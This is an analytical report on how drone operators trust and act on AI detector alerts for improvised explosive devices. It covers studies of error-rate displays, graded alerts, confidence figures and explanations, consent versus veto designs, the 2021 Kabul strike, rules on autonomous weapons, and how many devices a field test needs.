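Operators form an opinion of a detector as they work with it. The information shown with each alert, such as an error rate, a grade, a confidence figure or an explanation, influences that opinion. An operator who trusts the detector more may also accept more of its mistakes, so higher trust alone is a poor test of a display, although designers often use it as one.

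### Trust, perceived reliability and behaviour

Trust is the operator's attitude that the detector will help when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake would do harm. Perceived reliability is the operator's estimate of how often the detector is right, such as about 80% of the time. Behaviour is how the operator responds to an alert or the absence of one. These three can differ. For example, a pilot may think poorly of a detector but still accept its alerts because there is no time to check them. In the simulated IED search by Guznov and colleagues, the groups gave different estimates of the aid's reliability but reported similar trust.

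Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, or by asking people to mark a point on a line between no trust and complete trust. They measure perceived reliability by asking people to estimate the detector's reliability as a percentage, then comparing the estimate with the true figure. They measure behaviour using logs of which alerts a person opened, accepted without looking, or ignored, and whether the person changed an answer after seeing the detector's.

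Trust questionnaires can miss even a large difference in detector accuracy. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 trained US Army drone operators a one-hour simulated mission with software that reported possible armoured vehicles. The software was 90% accurate for 11 operators and 70% accurate for the other 11. Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. Two individual questions did, including one about whether operators would believe the system over themselves when unsure. But picking out individual questions raises the risk of a chance finding, and the groups were small.

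It is also unclear how far trust drives behaviour. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports that trust helped to explain why false alarms changed people's compliance, but not why misses changed their reliance. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, likewise describe doubts about the common theory that an alarm's reliability changes trust, which then changes behaviour. Designers therefore can't assume that raising trust scores will change how operators act, or that any change will be an improvement.

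### How trust changes with experience

Most studies measure trust once, at the end. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, instead model how it rises and falls with each success or failure. They represent a person's trust at any moment as a Beta distribution, a probability curve over values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape. The predicted trust is the average of the curve:

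trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Each time the detector is right, α grows by a fixed amount, w_s, and each time it is wrong, β grows by a fixed amount, w_f. The model estimates both weights and the starting values of α and β separately for each person. For most people, w_f is larger than w_s, so a failure usually moves trust more than a success does.

In one illustration, Guo and Yang set w_s to 20 and w_f to 50. With those weights and invented starting values, a short run looks like this:

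| Detector's latest judgement | α | β | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Right | 120 | 50 | 71% |
| Right | 140 | 50 | 74% |
| Wrong | 140 | 100 | 58% |
| Right | 160 | 100 | 62% |

After the error, the detector has to be right seven times in a row to bring trust back to 74%. Later errors lower trust much less. If the same person had seen 90 correct judgements and 10 wrong ones, trust would be 78%, and one more error would lower it only to 76%.

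With long experience, the starting values stop mattering and trust settles at

long-run trust = (r × w_s) ÷ [r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f]

where r is the detector's reliability. With the weights above, that is 78% for a detector that is right 90% of the time, 62% at 80% and 48% at 70%.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment with 39 people. Each person used a joystick to control four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, and could see only one of the two tasks at a time. A threat detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable helped them. Each person did 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust in the detector after each one.

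The model predicted the rest of a person's trust ratings from the first ten and every tenth one after that, with a typical error of about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Two older models had errors of 10 and 14 points, although Guo and Yang had adapted them to use only the detector's record of successes and failures. Most people's trust changed a lot at first and then settled, as the model predicts. But some people's ratings kept rising and falling, and four people reported almost no trust throughout. A display that suits the average operator may therefore do little to help someone who has almost no trust in the detector.

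The model assumes that people see at once whether the detector was right, which is seldom true in IED search. It also doesn't specify what an operator counts as a success. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects and five devices, only 4% of the alerts are correct. With the same weights, an operator who judges the detector only by its alerts would end up with a trust of about 2%, while one who also counts every unmarked object as a success would end up at about 98%. The second operator has probably counted any missed device as a success too.

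The model also weights all failures equally, whether they are false alarms or misses. A team that wanted to predict trust in an IED detector would probably need at least two failure weights and some way to show operators the misses.

### Stating error rates

The simplest display shows operators how often the detector is wrong, which can be measured in several ways. Because devices are rare, most alerts can be false even when the detector has a high hit rate, so an operator who sees only the hit rate may overestimate the chance that an alert is real.

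In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) tested three ways of stating a detector's error rates. Their 60 participants, all students, did a joystick task while looking for a person in drone images. One group was told the overall share of the detector's judgements that were correct. Another was told the predictive values, which are the shares of alerts (PPV) and non-alerts (NPV) that are correct. The third was told the hit rate and the correct rejection rate. Each student did 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one, and their group's figures stayed on the screen.

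| | Overall share correct | Predictive values | Hit and correct rejection rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figures shown for the weaker detector | 74% | 54% and 92% | 87% and 69% |
| Silences accepted without checking, weaker detector | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Silences accepted without checking, stronger detector | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Correct decisions about threats, weaker detector | 84% | 86% | 85% |
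| Total score, weaker detector | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |

Students who saw predictive values checked least often when the detector gave no alert. Those who saw hit and correct rejection rates checked most often and had the lowest total scores. Students who checked less scored higher because they had more time for the joystick task. The kind of figure shown did not significantly affect trust, how often students accepted alerts without checking, or how well they detected threats.

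Du and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid showing hit and correct rejection rates directly. They treat the predictive values as a standard for good behaviour, so that with a negative predictive value of 92%, operators should accept the detector's silence about 92% of the time. But an operator can't know which 8% of silences are wrong, so checking makes sense only if it gains more points on average than it loses. A correct decision earned at most 5 points, so checking a silence gained at most 0.4 points on average (8% of 5). If switching to the other display lost more joystick points than that, the best policy was never to check.

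In an IED search, missing a device is far worse than losing a few points, so the behaviour that lowered scores in this experiment might be what a drone team wants. Showing operators an accurate NPV could discourage that behaviour. In the earlier example of five devices among 10,000 objects, the NPV stays above 99.9% even if the detector finds only 14% of the devices, and an operator could take that figure as a reason to stop searching unmarked ground.

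A better display might show a different figure for each decision. For alerts, the operator needs the PPV, such as "about 4 in 100 alerts here are real". For unmarked ground, the operator needs to know how many devices the detector misses, such as "on similar ground, it missed 3 of 10 test devices". Du and colleagues cite research in which people reasoned more accurately with counts like these than with percentages, but they didn't test counts themselves. The students in their study also didn't know how common threats were, which made the hit rate especially hard to use.

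The experiment also had no group that received no figures, so it can't show that disclosing error rates is better than withholding them. Du and colleagues review earlier results, which are mixed. In one study, people who learned how many errors an aid had made in 200 pictures of military terrain rated it more favourably than people who did not. In another, knowing the overall success rate helped people supervise four simulated drones. But telling people an aid's hit rate brought no clear benefit in a monitoring task, and showing the likelihood of a target did not help people separate targets from noise in simulated sonar. In the naval-mine experiment by Knocton and colleagues, stating the false-alarm rate raised trust but did not help people find more mines.

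### Graded alerts

Graded alerts, also called likelihood alarms, include the two-level alerts described earlier. A grade gives the operator information about one particular alert, unlike a stated error rate, which describes all the alerts together.

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alerts on people who did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers for a signal. They concluded that graded alerts can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, also compared graded with on-off alarms when people had a second task. According to Du and colleagues, that work suggests that such aids improve performance on the other task, by freeing attention for it, more than they improve detection. That could still help a pilot who is also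 judging alerts.

Graded alarms can also improve people's decisions about alerts. Wiczorek and colleagues found that people made the most wrong decisions with an on-off alarm, fewer with a three-level alarm, and the fewest with a four-level alarm. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found that people with graded alarms may respond less often overall but are more likely to respond to true alarms. The benefit was clearest under high workload.

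Responding to fewer alerts saves time but makes it more likely that the operator will miss a device, which can have serious consequences. In the earlier two-threshold example, an operator who opened only half of the 91 lesser alerts would save about 15 minutes, at 20 seconds each. On average, though, one device in every two searches would go unexamined, and the disposal team would not be sent to it. Researchers could still record the operator's behavior as better discrimination between true and false alarms.

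The most recent experiment found that graded alerts can make performance worse. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had students look for weapons in X-ray images of bags, with an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The on-off version showed "danger" or "safe", and the graded version added "warning" and "possible safe". At 70% and 80% reliability, results with the two versions did not differ significantly. At 90%, students did worse with the graded version. Their sensitivity (d′) with it was 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56, whereas they slightly outperformed the aid with the on-off version.

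Zhou suggests that extra messages confuse people when the aid is nearly always right. That is plausible, but students could have ignored the extra levels and treated "warning" as "danger", so they lost no information by having the grades. Each reliability level also had only six students. Zhou excluded one student for being less accurate than the aid, which makes the students as a group look better.

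Zhou's design graded bags that triggered no alert as well as those that did. At 80% reliability, a bag marked "possible safe" had a 20% chance of holding a weapon, and a bag marked "safe" had a 5% chance. The on-off version gave both kinds of bag the same label. A drone display could similarly shade ground where the detector's score fell just below the alert threshold, or where shadow and vegetation made its output less reliable. The operator would then know which ground without alerts to search first. There seems to be no published test of this for explosive devices, and the shading would draw attention away from unshaded ground, where the detector may also have missed something.

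### Confidence figures

A display can also show a confidence number for each alert. The number is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. For example, about 70% of all objects marked "70%" should be devices. Raw detector scores are not probabilities, so operators may misread them if the display prints them on the box around each object.

Even a calibrated probability may mislead operators when devices are rare. In the 10,000-object example, an average alert would show a probability of about 4%. An operator could reasonably decide to ignore it, although the marked object is about 86 times as likely to be a device as an average object on that road. A raw score of 0.9 would attract attention but badly overstate the danger. Showing the probability beside the team's rule for action, such as "4%: check anything above 0.1%", might work better than either number alone.

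Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, tested a confidence display on 30 US pharmacists. The pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images, helped by an AI that was right 82% of the time. Half of them also saw a plot of 50 predictions from the same model. The predictions bunched together when the model was certain and spread out when it was not. After each of 100 bottles, the pharmacists learned whether they had been right and rated their trust in the AI.

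Pharmacists with the plot trusted the AI more at the end, although the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04). Their average trust over the session was not significantly higher. What happened after each type of judgement is more useful to know:

| What the AI did | Cases | How the plot changed the effect on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved a correct drug | 60 | Trust rose more |
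| Rejected a wrong drug | 22 | Trust fell, but rose without the plot |
| Rejected a correct drug | 16 | No clear difference; trust fell either way |
| Approved a wrong drug | 2 | Trust fell more |

The second row is the most worrying for IED search, because rejecting a wrong drug is equivalent to correctly marking a device. The AI was right in all 22 cases, but the plot showed a wide spread in 16 of them, and the pharmacists seem to have trusted the AI less because it appeared uncertain. Most of the trust gained with the plot came from the 60 correct approvals, where it showed a solid green bar. Those approvals correspond to ground with no alert, where a drone display would normally show no plot. An IED operator would mostly see plots of doubtful objects, so the same plot might lower trust in correct alerts.

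The large fall in the last row also makes sense, because the AI had been confident and wrong, which is the most dangerous kind of error, but there were only two such cases. Kim and colleagues did not analyse whether the plot made the pharmacists more accurate, so the result does not show whether a similar display would help drone operators catch a device the AI had missed.

People may also misuse an accurate confidence figure because they overrate their own judgement. In a fact-checking study, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people gave too little weight to confident AI predictions, mainly for this reason. Doubts about the AI mattered less. If the same is true of drone operators, a display that only shows the detector's strengths would not address the main cause. Showing operators their own record on test images might help more.

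The best policy in that study was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and to give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. In IED search, this policy would be dangerous if developers applied it to footage with no alerts, because the detector assigns high confidence to nearly all the ground being empty, including the places where it failed to recognise a device.

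### Explanations

An explanation gives a reason for the detector's result, such as the features that raised the score. This should let an operator notice a bad reason and reject the alert, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong result more convincing.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting verdicts from software that detects cyberattacks on a drone's communications. Participants judged network and flight data and had no images to search. All 57 had some experience with AI. Each reviewed 20 verdicts, of which 14 were right and six were wrong. One group saw only the verdict. Another had a dashboard that charted the features behind the verdict, showed what changes would have reversed it and let them try other values. The third could ask a chatbot about the same evidence.

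Participants answered once before using the interface and again afterwards, so Nguyen and colleagues could separate justified switches from unjustified ones. A switch is justified when a person gives up a wrong answer for the software's right one, and unjustified when a person gives up a right answer for the software's wrong one. The paper's measure of justified switching is relative positive AI reliance. Its second measure, relative positive self-reliance, is the share of right answers that people kept, so the table shows the remainder, which is the share they abandoned.

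| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Justified switches, as a share of the chances to make one | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Unjustified switches, as a share of the chances to make one | 43% | 71% | 89% |
| Final answers that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both interfaces made people more accurate, mainly because people agreed more often with the software, which was usually right. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%, barely below the chatbot group and only slightly below the dashboard group.

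The first and last rows can also be used to estimate how often people agreed with right and wrong verdicts, assuming each answer was a simple yes or no. With the verdict only, people accepted about 76% of the right verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones. These figures were 93% and 70% with the dashboard, and 93% and 80% with the chatbot. The dashboard therefore raised agreement with right verdicts but didn't reduce agreement with wrong ones, while the chatbot raised both.

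The dashboard looks worse on unjustified switches than on this estimate. One reason may be that unjustified switches cover only cases where the software was wrong and the person had first answered correctly, at most six per person and usually fewer. With 19 people in each group, the gap between 71% and 89% could also be chance. It is safer to conclude that neither interface helped people reject the software's mistakes.

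Trust ratings alone would not have revealed this, because they were almost identical for the dashboard (4.20) and the chatbot (4.23). People also found the chatbot slightly more useful. Nguyen and colleagues had deliberately made the software's confidence figures unreliable, so that they were sometimes high when it was wrong and low when it was right. This forced people to look at the evidence, but it removed a cue that a well-calibrated system could have provided.

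A study at Aalborg University in Denmark more closely resembled an operator's work with drone alerts. Eight people, most of them from the Danish emergency services, watched for alerts from five simulated drones looking for a missing person. Each alert opened a photograph with a red box around the object. Half of the time, the display also listed the type of object, its colours and a confidence percentage. Participants had two and a half minutes to handle either 15 or 35 alerts, marking each for inspection or ignoring it.

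All eight participants preferred the version with explanations. But the explanations did not make them significantly faster (3.7 seconds per alert with explanations and 3.8 without) or lower their workload. The explanations may also have made them miss more objects. Participants ignored roughly 44% of the objects that deserved inspection when they had explanations, and 23% when they did not (p = 0.052; percentages converted back from the transformed scores used in the analysis).

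That difference is too uncertain to attribute to the explanations. Each version used different photographs, so those shown with explanations may have been harder, and the researchers themselves decided which objects deserved inspection. The participants' comments are more informative. Some said they relied heavily on the confidence percentage, apparently without realising what it meant. It was the AI's confidence that the object was, for example, clothing, but they seem to have treated it as the chance that the object belonged to the missing person. An IED operator could make the same mistake with a label such as "metal container, 95%", which gives little information about whether the container is a bomb.

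Explanations also draw attention away from the picture. In another Aalborg experiment, reported in *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), novices supervising simulated robots were more likely to fixate on alerts when the display showed explicit warnings. In live video, where a spot may be visible for eight seconds, reading even a short list of reasons takes up much of the viewing time. A conversation with a chatbot would be practical only for recorded images.

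The most useful explanation from an image detector may be one that the operator can check against the picture. For example, "straight edge and disturbed soil" gives the operator two features to look for. Nguyen and colleagues propose going further to prevent quick agreement, with a system that requires the operator to match the AI's claim to a particular piece of evidence before agreeing. They have not tested this, and it would add time to every alert it covered.

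### Practice on the detector's errors

Operators could also learn the detector's weaknesses in training, before they rely on it. This matters most for misses, which operators in the field may never find out about. An instructor who knows where the test devices are can show operators every one the detector missed.

The drone experiments already include a little of this. Before the main task, Du and colleagues gave their students eight practice trials, with two hits, two misses, two false alarms and two correct rejections. Everyone had the same practice, so its effect is unknown. They also told the students that the practice detector was only an illustration, because it was wrong half the time and would otherwise have given them a false impression of the real one.

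That impression could be strong. In Guo and Yang's model, with the weights and starting values used above, four successes and four failures would lower trust from 67% to 42% before the real work began. A realistic mix of examples would avoid this but might contain hundreds of harmless objects for each miss. A sensible compromise would be to teach the kinds of error with a concentrated set of examples and then state how often each kind occurs.

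Training should use examples to teach operators when to doubt the detector. Suppose a detector misses 10% of devices on bare soil and 80% in long grass. A trainee who learns only that it misses 45% overall will search bare soil too much and long grass too little. A trainee who has seen ten examples of devices missed in long grass will know to slow the drone down there. But a new software version can change where the detector misses devices, and operators trained on the old version will then search the wrong ground. They would need retraining after each significant update.

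Nguyen and colleagues mention earlier work on tutorials that reveal an AI's limitations, but their own tutorial taught people only how to use the interface. No published study appears to have measured whether practicing on examples that a detector missed helps operators find IEDs.

### When more trust does harm

Wilson and colleagues warn against raising trust for its own sake. They distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, from disuse, which is rejecting it when it would help. Army operators show disuse when they land the Shadow drone by hand, although its automatic landing is highly reliable. More trust would probably help these operators, but it would make misuse worse.

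Whether trust helps in IED search depends on how many devices the detector finds. Suppose a new display makes operators accept 10 percentage points more of the correct alerts. It also makes them search less carefully where there is no alert, so they find 10 percentage points fewer of the unmarked devices. On a road with five devices, the average effect would be:

| Detector's hit rate | Extra marked devices reported | Unmarked devices no longer found | Net change |
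| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.05 | +0.40 |
| 14% | 0.07 | 0.43 | −0.36 |

An increase in trust that helps with the first detector does harm with the second. The two could be the same detector on familiar and unfamiliar ground, and an operator who learned to trust it in one province may trust it just as much in the next. Zhou's students found this kind of trust attractive. When the aid was 90% reliable, they gave their highest ratings to a version that hid every bag the aid judged safe, although it would have hidden three of the 30 weapons in every 100 bags.

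A display should therefore raise the operator's agreement with the detector when the detector is right and lower it when the detector is wrong. To do this, it must give the operator information about where the detector makes errors. A warning that the detector performs badly in long grass can help, as can a confidence figure that is lower for wrong alerts. A statement that the detector is 90% accurate is not enough, because it applies equally to every alert.

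Teams can test this with recorded flights over ground where they know the position of every device. Operators would judge similar scenes with and without the new display, and the team would separately count correct alerts accepted, false alerts accepted, devices the detector missed but operators found, and empty ground reported as dangerous. The test set needs plenty of cases in which the detector is wrong. With only six wrong verdicts, as in the intrusion study, one unusual case can change the result.

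## From an alert to an action

The same alert can lead to another pass by the drone, a halted convoy or, in a military operation, a missile strike. A team should therefore decide in advance how much evidence it needs for each response.

### What happens after the operator accepts

The easiest response is to look again, in a replay or on another pass. If the object still looks suspicious, the operator can use a different sensor or ask a second person to judge the footage. The operator then reports it to whoever can halt the convoy, reroute it or send a disposal team. In a military operation, a commander may also order a strike on a vehicle or on people believed to be planning an attack.

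| Response | Can the team undo it? | Result if the alert was false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second pass or another sensor | Yes | The team loses battery and a few minutes |
| Halt | Mostly | The convoy waits, perhaps in an exposed place |
| Reroute | Only until the vehicles set off | The convoy may use a road that nobody has searched |
| Clearance | Not once people have walked up to the object | Staff take a risk for nothing |
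| Strike | No | People may die |

The rule for alerts, which weighs the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss, also applies to each of these responses. If a needless halt is a thousandth as bad as driving onto a bomb, a 0.1% chance of a device justifies halting. If killing innocent people is ten times as bad as leaving a threat in place, a strike is justified only when the probability of a threat is above 91%. The required probability is even higher if a cordon or another road would deal with the threat nearly as well.

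Further checks can raise the probability:

odds after a check = odds before × (share of real devices that pass ÷ share of harmless objects that pass)

In the earlier search of 10,000 objects, the detector marked, on average, 4.5 of the five devices and 100 harmless objects. Suppose each check passes 90% of the real devices and 10% of the harmless objects that reach it. Passing a check then multiplies the odds that an object is a device by nine.

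| | Chance that the object is a device | Devices still under suspicion, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert alone | 4% | 4.5 |
| After passing one check | 29% | 4.1 |
| After passing two | 78% | 3.6 |
| After passing three | 97% | 3.3 |

Three checks give strong proof, but they wrongly dismiss more than a quarter of the devices the detector found. A team that required all three before halting a convoy would drive over some of them. It makes more sense to halt early and require strong proof only for responses that can kill someone.

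Time is another reason to halt early. Suppose a convoy follows 1 km behind the drone at 5 metres per second, so it reaches a marked spot 200 seconds after the drone. If the first check takes 40 seconds, another pass 90 and a second opinion 60, the drivers have 10 seconds to stop. If the convoy halts after the first check, the team can make the other pass and get the second opinion while it waits.

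The probabilities in the table also assume that the checkers' errors are unrelated. If the second and third checkers see the same clip and make the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at 29% no matter how many people agree.

### Waiting for consent or acting unless stopped

Somebody also has to decide what the system does when the operator does nothing. In a consent design, the system waits for approval, while in a veto design it acts unless the operator intervenes.

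*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared these designs in a simulated search for a safe convoy route. Each of the 41 participants, most of whom had little or no drone experience, supervised four self-flying drones in four five-minute missions. Participants had to classify the soldiers in the drones' photographs as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose the route with no enemies. In every mission the drones failed to photograph two targets, and in the three versions where they suggested or assigned labels, they also got two labels wrong.

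| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The participant's job | Choose each label | Choose each label after seeing a suggestion | Confirm or change a label already filled in | Correct labels if necessary |
| Targets correctly identified | 84% | 85% | 89% | 89% |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 61 | 61 | 54 | 53 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

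Consent and veto led to significantly better identification and lower workload than the other two versions, and did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. However, participants using veto left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues recommend consent because it saved people effort while keeping them involved in each decision.

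The evidence for preferring consent to veto is fairly weak. Rebensky and colleagues report no significance test for the uncorrected labels or the missed targets, and the difference between one wrong route and two could easily be chance. They also excluded six people whose trust ratings or number of manually taken photographs were far from the average. Participants recovered missed targets by taking photographs manually, so the exclusions may have affected the comparison of missed targets.

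In the veto version, the drones found and correctly labelled 22 of the 26 targets, so someone who did nothing would have got about 85% right. Participants got 89% right, which means they added about one correct target per mission.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper studied the same question with simulated drones in 2002. According to Rebensky and colleagues, the gains were largest when the automation asked for consent, compared with manual control and more autonomous operation. The likely reason is that manual operators got no relief from their workload, while operators of the most automated version no longer followed events closely enough to step in. But in another simulation, where one person managed four drones attacking targets under time pressure, the version that acted unless the operator stopped it did best on several measures, but not all.

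The "veto" in the route study also let participants change labels that the drones had already assigned, which a real veto would not allow. A strike can't be corrected afterwards, so an operator has to veto it before the weapon is released, and may miss that moment while busy with another alert.

For IED alerts, the choice between consent and veto matters most when the operator runs out of time. Suppose the operator never gets to a fifth of the 104 alerts in the earlier search. Those 21 alerts include about one real device. With consent, the system reports none of them, so the device is missed. With veto, it reports all 21, and the disposal team has to deal with about 20 harmless objects as well as the device.

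Veto therefore suits steps that are easy to undo, such as saving a clip, stopping the drone or marking a spot as unchecked. Automatically halting the convoy is harder to justify. Even if only the 13 highest-scoring alerts could trigger a halt, the convoy would stop 13 times in that hour, about ten of them for false alarms. Sending people on foot or using force should require consent.

Consent can become a formality, though, because a hurried operator can approve a label that is already filled in without looking at the picture. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised a similar concern at a hearing in Washington in September. When approval requests come faster than people can check them, the system is effectively a weak veto system.

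### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

US forces watched the driver of a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul from the air for eight hours before firing on the car, which they had mistaken for a bomb threat. The strike killed three men and seven children. No AI alert is known to have been involved, but the case shows that a group of people can watch drone video for hours without correcting a false belief.

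Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, conducted the official review with a team that interviewed 29 people. He attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what a person already believes. Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he describes the failure as an "aggregate process breakdown" that involved many people.

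Even eight hours of surveillance can be a weak check if everyone involved already suspects the driver, because they tend to see each new event as part of the plot. Suppose the car makes several stops and picks up passengers. An attacker might do that, but so might someone on an ordinary working day, so it should barely change the odds. A team that counts each such event as further proof becomes more confident than the evidence justifies.

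Adding viewers doesn't prevent false alarms if they share the same suspicion. If three analysts each have a 20% chance of mistaking an innocent car for a threat, and their errors are independent, all three will make the mistake less than 1% of the time (0.2³). If the second and third adopt the first one's view, all three will be wrong 20% of the time, but a commander will hear three people agree in both cases.

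CBS News reports that the footage also showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch. Nobody noticed the child, though there was probably still enough time to call off the strike. The investigators knew how the strike had ended and could replay the footage. In Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said points out that they also had weeks to review data that the strike team had to judge in hours. Still, a strike team can give one person the sole job of looking for bystanders. That person would be less likely to miss a child than someone who is also watching the car.

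According to a news report carried by The Truth International, Said found that better communication might have raised more doubts about the strike but may not have prevented it. US forces were under stress, and a suicide bombing had hit the crowded airport area days earlier. In those conditions, a doubt may have little effect unless someone has the authority to stop the strike because of it.

Sources disagree about how far the case can be generalised. Said called the strike "very unique" and warned against drawing conclusions about other drone operations. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises the findings as too narrow and argues that the case raises questions about the methods behind the whole programme. Because the full report is classified, outsiders can't check which clues the team misread, or how much of the error was due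 to confirmation bias rather than the other failures.

An AI alert could create the same problem by giving everyone the same suspicion at the start. A second reviewer should see the clip without the AI's box, its score or the first operator's answer. The team could also mix in some clips that nobody considers suspicious, so that being sent a clip doesn't hint that it's suspicious. The team also needs evidence from another sensor or from someone who knows the place before it responds in a way it can't undo.

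### Official rules in 2026

In mine action, the main rules concern the evidence needed before people can use land. The *Land Release Research Agenda*, from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), describes land release as an evidence-based process. Teams must make "all reasonable effort" to identify, define and remove any presence or suspicion of explosive ordnance, through surveys, clearance or both. Each country's mine action authority defines what meets that standard. GICHD's *Technical Note 07.11/03* (2021) gives more detailed guidance, but such notes are only advisory.

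The operator's judgement is one piece of evidence in a longer process. Norwegian People's Aid uses drones extensively in the survey stage, when staff map hazardous areas from direct and indirect evidence, according to its paper *Quantifying the Impact of AI-augmented Drone Imagery Analysis on Non-Technical Survey*. A confirmed alert can help to put a field on that map. The absence of alerts is much weaker evidence for taking it off, and a team should ask the national authority how far it can rely on that absence.

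The rules on force are stricter, but they may not cover the detector. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapon systems with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it does not apply to an unarmed drone that looks for IEDs. If the drone operator's report leads to a strike, the law of war applies to the strike, but the directive sets no standard for how the operator checks the alert.

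Even where the directive applies, it does not specify how much a person must do. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says no single level of judgement suits every case. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage targets that a person has selected, are exempt from that review. They must still pass realistic tests, and their displays must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's.

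In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the phrase about human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Other countries use different wording, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners.

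No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons settles the matter. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that at a Geneva conference in November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

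### Testing the operator and detector together

The directive also requires the armed services to watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. Teams that use IED detectors would do well to retest them after each software update or move to new terrain.

Norwegian People's Aid reports that surveys with AI had up to 2.85 times greater "accuracy", but its proxy for accuracy was the share of the assigned land that teams identified as hazardous. That share would also rise if a team wrongly marked a safe field as hazardous. A test on ground where the locations of devices are already known avoids this problem.

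#### How many devices a test needs

Suppose a team wants to show that its operators and detector together miss fewer than 5% of devices. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, the chance of finding all n devices in a test would be 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

The team therefore has to find 59 devices without a miss. If the test plan allows one miss, the team needs 93 devices, and if it allows two, the team needs 124. The team must choose the number of devices before the test starts, because adding more after a failure gives a poor system extra chances to pass. To show a miss rate below 1%, the team has to find 299 devices without a miss.

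These numbers are larger than those in most field trials. The UN Development Programme's trial in Ukraine had 33 items in its two areas. Even a team that found all 33 would have shown only that its miss rate was below about 9%.

A team that misses only 2% of devices has a 30% chance of finding all 59, so failing the 59-device test doesn't prove that a team is unsafe. Passing isn't enough unless the team also keeps its false alarms low. The result applies only to devices and ground similar to those in the test. Fifty-nine frames of one device, or 59 copies of one replica in one field, provide much less information than the formula assumes.

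#### Realistic base rates and seeded images

The harder problem is keeping devices as rare in the test as they are on a real route. On a route with one device every 100 km, a drone flying at 18 km per hour would need about 330 hours to pass 59 of them. Putting all 59 into one afternoon would make the test practical, but the operator would soon learn to expect devices and would probably miss fewer than on a real route.

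Airport security partly solves this problem by inserting artificial threats into the X-ray images of real bags during normal work and telling the screener afterwards that the threat was a test. A drone team could do the same with recorded images of inert devices. At one test image per hour, collecting enough results would take 59 hours of work, spread over several weeks.

The team should add the test devices to the images before the detector processes them. The detector then marks some and misses others, so the test measures the whole system. If the devices are added afterwards, the operator sees either no boxes around them or boxes that the tester drew. The software also has to reveal each test before a report goes out, or a disposal team may travel to a site where there is no real bomb.

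Test images also raise the base rate of targets. If five real devices occur per 10,000 objects, adding 20 artificial ones makes targets five times as common. This may help operators stay ready to report a device, but if the team stops adding test images after the test, the measured miss rate will probably be lower than the rate in normal work. Operators may also learn to recognise the editing. In live video, an artificial object has to move and change size correctly as the drone passes, so placing inert devices on a real training route is probably better.

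#### Rejected alerts and unmarked ground

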